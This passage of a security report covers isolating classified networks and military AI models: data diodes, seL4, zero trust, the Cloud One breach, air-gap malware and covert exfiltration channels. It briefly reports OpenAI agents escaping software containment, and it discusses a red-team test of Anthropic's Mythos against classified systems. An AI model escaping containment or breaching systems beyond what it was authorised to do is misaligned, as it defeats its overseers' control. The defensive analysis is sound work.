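The truck may need unclassified drone video and Secret records at the same time. If it has room for two computers, a small cross-domain unit can connect them. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* describes a tactical unit tested at up to 800 Mbit/s, compared with 6 Gbit/s for the company's standard hardware. The slower speed is still ample for several video streams. The unit runs on a security-hardened version of Linux, so its filters depend on software as well as hardware. An enemy who captured the unit could also learn which messages its rules allow through.

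If there is room for only one computer, a separation kernel can divide it. The kernel is a very small operating system that gives each program its own memory, a fixed share of processor time and a short list of permitted connections. The processor's memory management unit checks every memory access against tables that the kernel sets up. A second unit does the same for devices such as graphics processors, which could otherwise write directly into another program's memory.

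The kernel controls those tables, so a flaw in it could undo the separation. Some developers have proved mathematically that their kernels are correct, but those kernels are still software controls. Programs may also share caches or a graphics processor, which can leak information between them.

The US defence research agency DARPA wanted to put more of this separation into hardware. Its Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security (GAPS) programme began with the idea that designers should specify which data must stay apart before they build a system. Software tools would then turn those requirements into protections that hardware enforces while the system runs (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security* adds that the technology should fit equipment with tight limits on size, weight and power.

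DARPA's programme poster *Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security (GAPS)* describes a plan for researchers to develop reliable high-speed links that need no replies, much like a data diode. They also worked on controllers that would inspect two-way traffic as it passed through. Northrop Grumman was responsible for integrating the parts.

These public accounts describe goals but give no test results. Four years after the programme's launch, *GAPS* (2023), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still described what the programme aimed to do. The idea suits a truck well, but there is no public evidence of how well it works.

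DARPA has published results for SSITH, a different secure-hardware programme. In a public test, 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours attacking its designs and found ten vulnerabilities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*. The result is encouraging for processors designed to resist common types of attack, but it is not evidence of how well GAPS separates classification levels.

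The Air Force also wants to handle several classification levels in one system. Collins reports that the Air Force's 2026 AI-First Strategy prioritizes an automated form of this multi-level security. The article promotes a conference run by its publisher and gives few technical details about the plan.

Collins describes an approach from Wilcom, who had warned about searches that return documents above an analyst's clearance. Wilcom recommends a single searchable index that filters documents by their attributes and the user's rights, because separate collections could lose context. The model and its prompts would stay inside the secure area. A single index would help an analyst combine information, but a flaw in the filter could expose documents at every classification level at once. In a truck, the index would also put more secrets in a computer that the enemy might capture.

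### The cost to the unit

Hitting a pothole can set off a tamper sensor. If each of 500 trucks has one false alarm every ten years, about one truck a week will lose its model. The crew may then have to wait for someone to deliver a new key. Designers can require two sensors to go off before the computer erases anything, but this gives an attacker more time to disable one of them.

The server that Maule tested has a one-button secure erase function and can be managed remotely. Such functions let staff erase a server remotely, but an enemy who took control of them could disable a whole group of servers.

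Model updates are slow over field radios. At 64 kbit/s, a 4 GB model takes almost six days to arrive, even if the connection never drops. If the update includes new programs, it also changes the software measurements, so staff have to seal the key again. Units may have different versions of the model, which may give different answers about the same truck.

These protections also make repairs harder. Technicians often find faults by reading memory or connecting to a debugging port, but a secure device blocks both. Crews may have to zeroize a broken computer before sending it away, which can erase the evidence of what went wrong.

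### A strong model at the rear or a small one forward

A commander can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the model at a guarded site and giving the truck only a radio connection to it.

| Situation | Strong model at the rear | Small model in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | The crew gets no answers | The model keeps working |
| The enemy captures the truck | The enemy may be able to query the model until staff block the login | The enemy may be able to copy the model |
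| A new version is ready | Staff install it at one site | Every truck needs an update |
| The crew needs video analysed | The truck has to transmit the video | The truck can analyse it on board |

The two can also work together. A small model in the truck could find vehicles in the video and send only still images of them to the rear, where the strong model compares the images with secret records. One 50-kilobyte image a minute averages less than 7 kbit/s, about one six-hundredth of a 4 Mbit/s video stream. If the connection fails, the crew still knows there are trucks on the road but can't tell whose they are.

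This arrangement works best if the small model is trained only on unclassified images. An enemy who captured it could still test camouflage against it, but could not recover classified training data. If the unit needs a model trained on classified images, the owner should plan for the enemy to capture it, as the designers of the EP-3's encryption devices did.

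## Comparison with software-only controls

Hardware isolation costs money, slows updates and limits what a unit can do, so a ministry may reasonably ask whether software could do the same job. The four common software options are firewalls, containers, hypervisors and formally verified kernels. A container separates a program from others on the same computer, but all containers share one kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory and devices. A hypervisor gives each virtual computer its own kernel. A formally verified kernel is a small kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification.

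The table treats each control alone, so the diode's row leaves out its proxies.

| Control | One fault that defeats it | What has to work correctly | Can an update repair it? | Two-way traffic | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Someone on site adds a return path | Optics, no code | No, but it rarely needs repair | No | $70 in parts to over $100,000 | Certificates up to EAL7 |
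| Hardware filter | A loose rule, or a hostile circuit design loaded into the chip | The chip, its design and the loading procedure | Yes if reprogrammable, after new tests | Yes, with a filter each way | Millions of dollars for a new cross-domain solution | Unpublished government tests |
| TEE | A flaw in the chip, its firmware or the protected program | All of these, plus the maker's signing keys | Firmware yes, circuits no | Yes | Built into many server chips, with up to 39% less output on untuned software | Makers' documents, published attacks |
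| Firewall | A flaw in its code, or one wrong rule | Its whole operating system, often millions of lines | Yes | Yes | Free software to expensive appliances | Product tests, incident reports |
| Container | A flaw in the shared kernel | That kernel, millions of lines | Yes | Yes | Usually free | Tests and wide use |
| Hypervisor | A flaw in it or its management tools | Both, often hundreds of thousands of lines or more | Yes | Yes | Free to expensive licences | Tests, incident reports |
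| Verified kernel | A processor fault, or wrongly assigned access rights | About 10,000 lines and the processor | Yes, but someone must redo part of the proof | Yes, where the rights allow it | Free code, costly to adapt | Mathematical proof, red-team tests |

### One flaw in a firewall

Suppose a firewall, instead of a diode, guards the link that carries drone video up to the secret network. Its rules allow the video in and block all outbound traffic. The rules are stored in memory, and the firewall's own software can change them because administrators need to update them. An attacker on the low side finds a flaw in the firewall's login page and exploits it with a malformed request, which makes the firewall run the attacker's code. The code deletes the rule against outbound traffic and perhaps the log entry recording the change.

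Story and den Besten exclude firewalls from their definition of a data diode for this reason. The same attacker might take over a diode's proxies, but no command can add a transmitter to the receiving end. Someone would have to enter the building with a cable to do that. The firewall attack is also easier to repeat, because it should work on every unpatched unit of the same model, while an attack on diodes would require a visit to each one.

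Attackers get in through software flaws more often than by any other route, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. Exploited flaws ranked first for the sixth year and began 32% of the intrusions whose starting point investigators could identify. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* gives 38% for early 2026. More than half of the exploited flaws were in network-facing software and required neither a login nor user action.

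Those percentages cover software of every kind. The evidence is less exact for firewalls and VPN gateways, which let remote staff into a network. The security vendor TrendAI reports that state-sponsored spies used to enter large organisations mainly by phishing and now increasingly start with such devices. Eclypsium, another vendor, says Verizon's breach report also describes a significant rise in attacks on network devices, though part of the increase comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases.

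Government networks have had this problem too. In 2025, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to find and examine affected Cisco firewalls after hackers broke into devices used by the government. A CISA official called the threat widespread, according to Rambler's *Хакеры взломали устройства Cisco, использующиеся в правительстве США*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report.

Hypervisors attract attackers because whoever controls one usually controls every virtual machine on it. Attackers targeted virtualization and backup systems more precisely in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant adds that the usual monitoring tools have traditionally not covered virtualization. AI agents are a newer concern. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had got past software containment more than once.

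Many intruders log in with a valid password instead of exploiting a software flaw. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) attributes 43.9% of the company's 2025 cases to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication, where a password alone was enough, and 24.6% to exploited flaws. Someone on the drone network who has stolen an analyst's password cannot use it to log in to the secret network through an inward diode, because a login session needs replies and the diode blocks them. The stolen password would still work from a desk inside the secret network.

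All these figures come from companies' customers, most of whom expose far more devices to the internet than a secret network does. They are good evidence that software boundaries fail often, but they don't measure how often a firewall between NIPRNet and SIPRNet fails.

### Repairs, changes and two-way traffic

The main practical advantage of software controls is that their owners can repair them. Staff can install a firewall patch the day it becomes available. By contrast, AMD cannot replace the root secret in a Milan processor, and Intel's customers would have to buy new chips to get stronger memory encryption.

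Owners often don't use that advantage. Eclypsium cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of the flaws on CISA's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities than they had before. Attackers are also getting faster. Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to 5. A secret network that imports patches once a month would wait about 15 days on average for each one. Fewer attackers can reach such a network, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be on the internet.

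A diode largely avoids this race. Chan and Zhou note that firewalls need regular firmware upgrades and that administrators often misconfigure them, while a diode seldom needs a patch and has little or nothing to configure.

Software is easier to adapt to a mission. If the field unit needs a new code for bridge-building equipment in its alerts, programmers can add one to a software filter in an hour, though approval will take longer. Engineers would need far more time to change a circuit. Software is also easier to inspect, because a ministry can check a program through a reproducible build but can't do the same with a processor.

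Some jobs need traffic in both directions. Chan and Zhou studied old control systems in power grids, where a diode can send measurements out to analysts but people have to relay any resulting instructions back. They propose a software alternative for grids that can't work this way.

In this design, a small computer called a protection agent monitors the shared line that connects the equipment in a substation. The control centre sends the agent an authenticated copy of every genuine command over a separate secure channel. If a command appears on the line without a matching copy, the agent treats it as false and acts to cancel its effect. Each local network needs only one agent, and the old equipment needs no changes.

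A diode is meant to keep attackers out, whereas this design assumes they already control some of the equipment. But the agent itself must then be secure. Chan and Zhou concede that someone who breaks into the substation could compromise the agent, but argue that the intruder could attach their own device to the line anyway. That argument is reasonable for a substation but less reassuring for a secret network, where an intruder may want to copy data without disturbing anything.

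### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known formally verified kernel is seL4, which is small enough to serve as the separation kernel in a truck's computer. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the first proof, which covered about 8,700 lines of C code.

They wrote a precise description of what the kernel may do in response to any request. They then used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to establish that

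B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, from any valid starting state and with any input. The code can therefore do only what the specification allows, so no request can make the kernel write past the end of a buffer or follow an invalid pointer. Both errors are common causes of successful attacks on ordinary kernels. The developers also fixed well over a hundred defects that the work exposed in the code.

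A specification can still allow leaks, so later proofs dealt with security directly. A 2011 proof showed that a program cannot change memory it has no right to change. A 2013 proof dealt with secrecy. If two runs of the truck's computer differ only in the Secret records, and the unclassified video program observes exactly the same things in both, no information about the records has reached it. The proof established that these observations are the same for everything that passes through the kernel, apart from timing. Researchers also compared the compiled machine code with the C code, so that users did not have to trust the compiler.

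The proofs' assumptions matter most for AI. The proofs assume that whoever sets up the system assigns access rights correctly, and that the processor and memory behave as documented, though a memory-bus attack can make them behave differently. The original work also assumed, without proof, that the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

Like any device that writes directly to memory, a GPU must stay within the limits set for it. If the imagery model runs on a GPU, the proof doesn't cover the GPU's driver and firmware. The truck's computer then depends on the hardware unit that restricts the GPU's memory access, and on the GPU clearing its own memory between tasks. The secrecy proof also leaves out timing, so it doesn't rule out leaks through a shared cache.

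The effort required limits how much code can be proved correct. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, or more if difficulty grew faster than length. Developers can instead prove a small kernel correct and use it to confine large unverified programs, such as a video decoder.

### The HACMS helicopter

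DARPA tested this arrangement in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, a red team (hackers hired to attack the system) could have taken it over quite easily. Engineers then rebuilt parts of its software, used seL4 to divide its mission computer into partitions and put the less trusted programs in their own partitions.

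In 2015, the red team got six weeks with the new system and control of the camera software in one partition. From there, the team tried to reach the functions the helicopter needed to fly. They could disrupt the software they already controlled, but they failed to break out of the partition or interfere with the rest of the aircraft.

The result is more impressive because DARPA let the red team start inside the camera software, where most attackers would first have to find a flaw to get in. The truck's computer would be in the same position after a hostile drone clip had taken over the video decoder. With seL4 correctly configured underneath, the attacker should be confined to the decoder and the video it was already allowed to read.

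The red team had six weeks, while the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues expects a top state attacker to spend years. The team attacked through software and did not take the processor to a laboratory. The helicopter's computer had a much simpler job than a server that runs a large AI model on several GPUs. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that a verified kernel can contain a compromised program, but weak evidence about equipment that an enemy has captured.

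### Hardware that runs code and code that needs hardware

Every product in the table combines hardware and software controls. A diode needs software proxies to carry ordinary traffic, and according to Chan and Zhou, some diodes also run a small amount of their own code on microkernels simple enough to verify formally.

Two FPGA filters with the same chip and the same rules can offer very different protection, depending on how the chip accepts new configuration files, which define its circuit. If it accepts them over a network port, an attacker who steals the signing key could replace the filter remotely, much as they could rewrite a firewall's rules. If it accepts them only through a connector inside a locked case, the attacker also needs someone with physical access to that connector.

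TEEs depend on firmware, and researchers have extracted AMD's root secret through it. A verified kernel depends on the processor's memory management unit. If that unit is faulty, the kernel's proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the machine.

So a buyer learns more by asking what an attacker would have to change and whether the attacker could reach it. An attacker on the low side of the drone video link can send anything the link allows but cannot touch the receiver's optics. Someone who captures the truck has physical access to all of its hardware, so a diode on its circuit board offers little protection.

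The controls also work well together because they fail in different ways. An inward diode stops a compromised video decoder from sending secrets back to the drone network, even if the kernel has a flaw. A verified kernel stops the same decoder from altering the Secret records, which the diode cannot do.

### Zero trust inside an isolated network

Many organisations have traditionally trusted requests from inside their own network, so an intruder who gets in can often move around freely. Zero trust requires systems to check every request, whatever its origin. UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust* describes its main elements as continuous authentication and separate rules for each critical part of the network. The Pentagon has ordered its services and agencies to meet baseline zero trust targets in 91 areas of activity by September 2027.

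If an analyst on the secret network wants to question the imagery model, the system checks the analyst's identity card, whether the computer has its latest updates, and whether the analyst's clearance and job allow the request. It then gives the analyst access to the model's question page for a limited time, but not to the server that stores the weights, because the analyst doesn't need that server.

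The same rules apply to machines. An attacker who uses a malicious clip to take over the computer that decodes drone video may then request the weights from the storage server. On an older network, the server might send them because the request came from inside it. Under zero trust, the server rejects and logs the request because the decoding computer is not on the list of machines allowed to read the weights.

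That record may be as useful as the refusal. In Mandiant's cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but 122 days in cyber espionage cases. In that time, someone with full use of a 1 Mbit/s outbound link could send 1.3 terabytes, more than the whole large model in the earlier example. The cap on that link protects the weights only if someone notices the theft in time, and logs of internal requests give staff a better chance of noticing it.

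Zero trust also limits what a careless contractor or someone with a stolen password can reach. But it is itself a software control. The software that applies its rules and checks identities runs on ordinary computers, and anyone who takes over those computers can grant themselves any access. An isolated site must run its own copy of this software. A truck without a radio link relies on stored permissions, so its computer may keep accepting a login that headquarters has already cancelled.

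### The Cloud One breach

The main public test of these weaknesses so far is a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's shared cloud platform. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, describes the platform as built on a zero trust architecture. It runs applications for personnel, pay, logistics and maintenance on infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet.

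On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into the US Air Force's Cloud One platform. One of its anonymous sources said the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software administrators use to manage the whole platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen any data, according to The Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. In early December the Defense Department had still not officially confirmed the attack. Ryan McArthur of the department's technology office told Bernstein that officials were working through their issues and that the reports relied on leaked information.

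The accounts also differ on timing. Reuters' sources said the discovery came during an upgrade, within about a month of the report. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), dates the intrusion to early 2026. If both are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for more than half a year on a platform that was supposed to check every request.

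The AP's only source for the extent of the damage, who was not authorised to speak publicly, called the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. According to Fakti.bg's *Hackers breached the U.S. Air Force cloud system*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made the narrower claim that the breach had not disrupted classified systems. A spy can read data without disrupting anything. There is no public evidence that the hackers reached classified systems, and no public account of what would have stopped them if they had tried.

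John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, told Bernstein that when a zero trust system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not speaking specifically about Cloud One, and his explanation may not fit it. If the hackers did reach the control plane through a software flaw, even well-written rules could have failed because the attackers had reached the software that enforces them, and a firewall can fail the same way.

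The response to the discovery also blocked updates to applications already on the platform, according to Reuters' sources, so Air Force staff could not install fixes just as other companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

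## What attacks on isolated networks show

The Cloud One platform was connected to other networks, so hackers could reach it remotely. Attackers who want secrets from a network with no outside connection need another route. In the publicly known malware cases, that route was usually a USB drive that a staff member plugged in. In several of the largest leaks, it was a person with permission to read the documents.

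### agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called agent.btz got into US military networks. According to Guri (2018), someone left an infected USB drive in the car park of a US base in the Middle East. Someone then plugged it into a laptop on US Central Command's network, and the worm spread unnoticed to other networks, both classified and unclassified. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

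The classified networks had no ordinary internet connection, but their computers accepted USB drives, so the worm could spread on the drives staff used to move files. It is not publicly known whether any secrets got out. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that the worm had created a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to foreign servers, but he didn't say that any had. According to the Slovak security company ESET (2021), some experts attribute the worm to the espionage group Turla, while others are not convinced.

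Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on a removable drive by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. A user only had to open the drive's folder for the code to run. Inside the plant, the worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

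Stuxnet carried all the instructions it needed, so its makers didn't have to send it commands or receive anything back. An inward diode leaves this kind of attack possible.

### How malware uses a USB drive as a network

ESET compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware tools, or "frameworks", that attackers built for air-gapped networks over 15 years. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Every framework did some kind of spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

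Most frameworks also infect a computer that is connected to the internet. In the drone example, an analyst might have a laptop on the unclassified network and a workstation on the secret one. The attacker infects the laptop, perhaps with an email attachment. When the analyst plugs in a USB drive, the malware hides a copy of itself on the drive. When the analyst then plugs the drive into the secret workstation, the malware runs, collects documents and puts them in a hidden part of the drive. The next time the drive is in the laptop, the malware uploads the documents.

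Although each trip may take a day, the average transfer rate can be high. If the analyst moves a 64 GB drive once a day and the malware fills it each time, the rate is 5.9 Mbit/s, almost six times the outbound cap in the data-centre example. The whole one-terabyte model would be copied out in 16 days. A careful attacker would use less of the drive, since the analyst would probably notice that it was full.

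About half the frameworks can only send data out, so the attacker can't send them new commands and they collect files by fixed rules. The others can also carry commands in, although most accept only simple ones, such as copying files that match a pattern or running a particular program from the drive. In a few cases, no internet-connected computer was involved, and ESET concluded that someone on site had probably prepared the drive, started the malware and carried the data away.

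More than 75% of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a Windows feature that starts programs from a drive automatically. A site can switch off autorun and block shortcut files without buying special hardware. ESET recommends dealing with these proven techniques before more exotic ones.

ESET counted only malware with a hidden offline way to communicate with the attacker, so its count would exclude a tampered software update that only corrupted data. The finding that all 17 used USB drives is therefore weak evidence about attacks through suppliers.

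Researchers don't always find out how data left an isolated network. Ramsay, a malware framework that emerged in 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder and attached copies of itself to programs on removable drives and shared folders. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, ESET could not determine how the operators retrieved the files from isolated machines.

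### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Researchers have reported more cases since that review. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that built two sets of tools for attacking air-gapped systems within five years. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and repeatedly targeted a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024.

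The embassy attack used three main tools. GoldenDealer detected USB drives and used them to deliver programs to the isolated computer. GoldenHowl gave the attackers several ways to control a machine, and GoldenRobo collected files and sent them out. The first infection required a user to click on a malicious program disguised as a folder. SecurityWeek reports that GoldenJackal extracted sensitive data from both victims. ESET could not link the group to any government, though a phrase in GoldenHowl's code suggests that its developers may speak Russian.

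The same method was still in use at the end of 2025. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026), of the security company Zscaler, describes Ruby Jumper, a campaign by a North Korean state-backed group. It begins when someone opens a malicious shortcut file. The first tool downloads others through Zoho WorkDrive, a commercial file-sharing service, so its traffic may look like ordinary office work. According to Zscaler, one of those tools, THUMBSBD, uses removable drives to pass commands and data between connected and air-gapped computers. The tools are good evidence of what the group can attempt, but finding them does not by itself prove that they reached an isolated network.

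### Whether a diode would have stopped these attacks

A diode has no effect on a USB drive that someone carries past it. It helps against attacks carried on drives only if it replaces the drives, so that the site can lock its USB ports. Story and den Besten present diodes as a more secure and convenient alternative to carrying USB drives across an air gap.

The table assumes that staff import files only through an inward diode and that every USB port is locked. Even then, an infected file could cross the diode, and somebody on the high side could still trigger the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used by opening the folder of imported files. A filter that accepts only expected formats would reject shortcuts and programs, but not a malicious document that exploits an unknown flaw.

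| Attack | Isolation at the time | Did data get out? | Would the diode stop entry? | Would it stop theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz | Classified networks whose computers accepted drives | Not publicly known | Only with a suitable filter | Yes, over that link |
| Stuxnet | Control systems without internet access | The sabotage didn't require it | Only with a suitable filter | It would not stop the sabotage |
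| GoldenJackal | Air-gapped government computers | Yes, according to SecurityWeek | Only with a suitable filter | Yes, over that link |

The same reasoning applies to Ruby Jumper, because THUMBSBD needs the drive to come back.

The assumption that ports stay locked is hard to meet. Analysts on the secret network need to send their results off it, and without an approved electronic route, they will ask to use a drive. Exempting one port on one workstation would restore the path these frameworks use. At a plant like Natanz, maintenance contractors also have to load new programs into the controllers, often from their own laptops. So a site that installs an import diode without a controlled way to export may gain very little protection against theft.

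### Leaks by people with authorised access

Three well-known leakers didn't need malware because their jobs gave them access to secret networks.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 documents, most of them from SIPRNet, and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. The Pentagon had restricted USB drives after agent.btz, but Manning's workplace still had disc burners. She copied files to rewritable discs, one labeled as Lady Gaga music, and took them to her own computer. Her clearance allowed her to read the documents, but she used Wget, an unapproved download program, to collect diplomatic cables in bulk, so a control on software or download volume might have raised an alarm.

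Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii who had worked as a system administrator, left in 2013 with a large collection of classified files. The House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents, a number he disputes. Administrators routinely moved and copied files, which made the theft harder to spot. The committee also said that he went well beyond his authorised access by obtaining colleagues' credentials through deception and searching their network drives.

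Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He posted classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed documents. Police arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and taking notes on it, but had failed to report this properly.

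A diode or guard would not have stopped any of this copying, because the documents left on discs, other storage or paper and never passed through an electronic link to a less secret network. A diode also does not monitor who reads what on the high side. Controls inside the building could have helped, such as removing disc burners, limiting bulk downloads, logging printouts and requiring a second person for some tasks. Isolation did force the leakers to carry something out, which gave security staff and colleagues a chance to notice.

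AI changes the problem in two ways. The weights of a large model are much bigger than most document collections, but size alone offers little protection if someone can reach an open port on the right server. One terabyte would fill more than 1,400 ordinary CDs, yet it fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An insider who can question a language model also no longer has to copy hundreds of thousands of documents to find the important ones, because they can ask the model for a two-page summary and remember it.

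### Radio, sound and light as covert channels

Malware that is already on an isolated computer but can't use a drive may be able to send data through the computer's physical side effects. For example, it can make the processor alternate between heavy and light work. This changes the electrical switching in the power supply, which gives off a weak radio signal. One frequency can represent a 0 and another a 1, and a nearby phone with a small antenna can pick up the signal.

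Most published demonstrations come from Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University. The exception in the table is a test of inaudible sound by Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz in Germany. The table lists the highest rate reported for each method, and rates often fall as the receiver moves away.

| Demonstration | Signal | Distance | Highest rate | Time to send a 4,096-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
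| AirHopper (2014) | Radio from a video cable to a phone | 1 to 7 m | 480 bit/s | 9 seconds |
| COVID-bit (2022) | Radio from a power supply | About 2 m | 1,000 bit/s | 4 seconds |
| ODINI (2018) | Magnetic field from a processor | 1 to 1.5 m | 40 bit/s | 1.7 minutes |
| Hanspach and Goetz (2013) | Near-ultrasonic sound between laptops | Up to 19.7 m | 20 bit/s | 3.4 minutes |
| Fansmitter (2016) | Noise from a cooling fan | Up to 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 4.6 hours |
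| LED-it-GO (2017) | Hard-drive light to an optical sensor | Line of sight | 4,000 bit/s | 1 second |

What such a channel can steal depends almost entirely on size. At 1,000 bit/s, a 4,096-bit key takes

4,096 / 1,000 ≈ 4.1 seconds

and a one-terabyte model takes

8 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 250 years.

The 10-kilobyte report from the data-centre example would take 80 seconds to transmit. A 4 GB field model would take about a year, which is too long for most thieves but possible if the receiver stays in place. The decryption key is again the easier target.

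All of these methods require an existing foothold in the network, which Guri assumes the attacker has. Gaining one would usually require one of the routes described above. The attacker also needs a receiver within range, such as a hidden device or an employee's phone that has been hacked without their knowledge. Researchers in a laboratory can choose a quiet room and place the receiver well, but an office has other machines, background noise and people who walk through the light beam.

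Shielding a room or rack with a metal enclosure weakens the radio signals that leave it. If power falls with the square of the distance, the 100 decibels of shielding in the SL5 draft would cut a 10-metre reception range to 0.1 millimetres. This calculation is rough because signals behave differently very close to their source. An open door or a badly fitted cable can also let much more signal through.

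Ordinary metal shielding is less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields, and ODINI reports that its signal could escape from a shielded enclosure. Shielding around a building also does nothing against a receiver inside it. Sound and light require separate measures, such as removing speakers and covering windows and indicator lights. Keeping phones out of the room is inexpensive and removes a likely receiver for several of the methods.

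**Use in the field.** As of 2021, ESET had found no actual or suspected use of these channels in any of the 17 frameworks. It mentioned alleged uses elsewhere, but none that had been publicly disclosed and reviewed by other experts. This is a reason to prioritize USB ports, though use of a channel that leaves no file behind would be hard to detect afterwards.

Spies have used radio to reach isolated equipment when they could add their own hardware. In 1984, American investigators found Soviet devices inside typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The devices had recorded keystrokes and transmitted them by radio. The New York Times reported in January 2014 that the NSA had used small circuit boards and modified USB plugs with radio transmitters to reach computers that were not online. A dedicated transmitter sends data faster and farther than a video cable, but someone has to install it,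 so the defence depends on controlling deliveries and inspecting equipment.

### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He was referring to Anthropic's Mythos and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner's account is second-hand, and nobody has published the test. If it is literally accurate, it is the most important public evidence about classified networks in years.

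Warner made the remark before the Senate Banking Committee while arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists an open hearing on AI that morning. Paganini's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) places the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing instead, perhaps because Warner is that committee's vice-chair.

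The Economist quoted him a few days later, and social media users then turned the quote into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, warned readers not to take the quote literally, writing that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". "Surely" suggests that Joshi was inferring this, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented similar conditions as facts about the test. The Tom's Hardware article also gave the date of the hearing as the date of the test.

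Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gave a more specific account later in June. An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together. The official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* calls the test an authorised red-team exercise and notes that there is no official NSA statement.

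Finding a flaw in a system is very different from breaking into it. A model might read a program's code and point out an error that an attacker could reach only from an administrator's desk. To break in, it has to reach the flaw, make the attack work and get past any remaining defences. The anonymous official's account is more cautious and detailed than Warner's, so it is probably more reliable, but neither man has publicly shown any evidence.

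The public accounts also don't establish where Mythos started. The testers may have given it a login on each network or copies of the software to examine. In that case, the result would concern weaknesses behind the boundary and provide almost no evidence about the boundary itself. If Mythos started on an unclassified network and got through a guard, the result would be alarming. The accounts also don't establish which systems Warner meant by "our", how much human experts helped, or whether any diodes or guards were in the path.

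There is one weak clue about what access Mythos had. Software that probes a live system needs to see how the system responds, and an inward diode lets no responses out. If Mythos did break into live systems within hours, it probably either started inside them or had a two-way connection.

Isolated networks run much of the same software as everyone else, so flaws in that software can affect them too. In November 2026, the NSA's internal classified network went offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the failure to urgent updates for PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. AI had helped researchers find the flaws the updates were meant to fix. The NSA spoke only of a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. On Clayton's account, the hurried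 repair disrupted the network without an attacker having to touch it.

Isolation limits who can reach such a flaw, but an insider with a login, or someone who gets a malicious file onto the network, could still exploit it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the US government that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". A ministry should therefore assume that hostile states will have similar tools.

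### What the public evidence leaves out

The known cases aren't enough to estimate how often isolation fails, because nobody has published the number of isolated networks or attempted attacks. The count of 17 attack frameworks in 15 years could mean that such attacks are rare or that researchers seldom find them.

The second explanation has some support. Three of ESET's 17 frameworks are known from Vault 7, a leaked collection of CIA documents, and ESET had found no samples of them in use. If outside researchers normally discovered two of every three such tools, the chance of missing all three would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. Three tools from one skilled agency are a very small sample, but they suggest that other frameworks have gone unnoticed.

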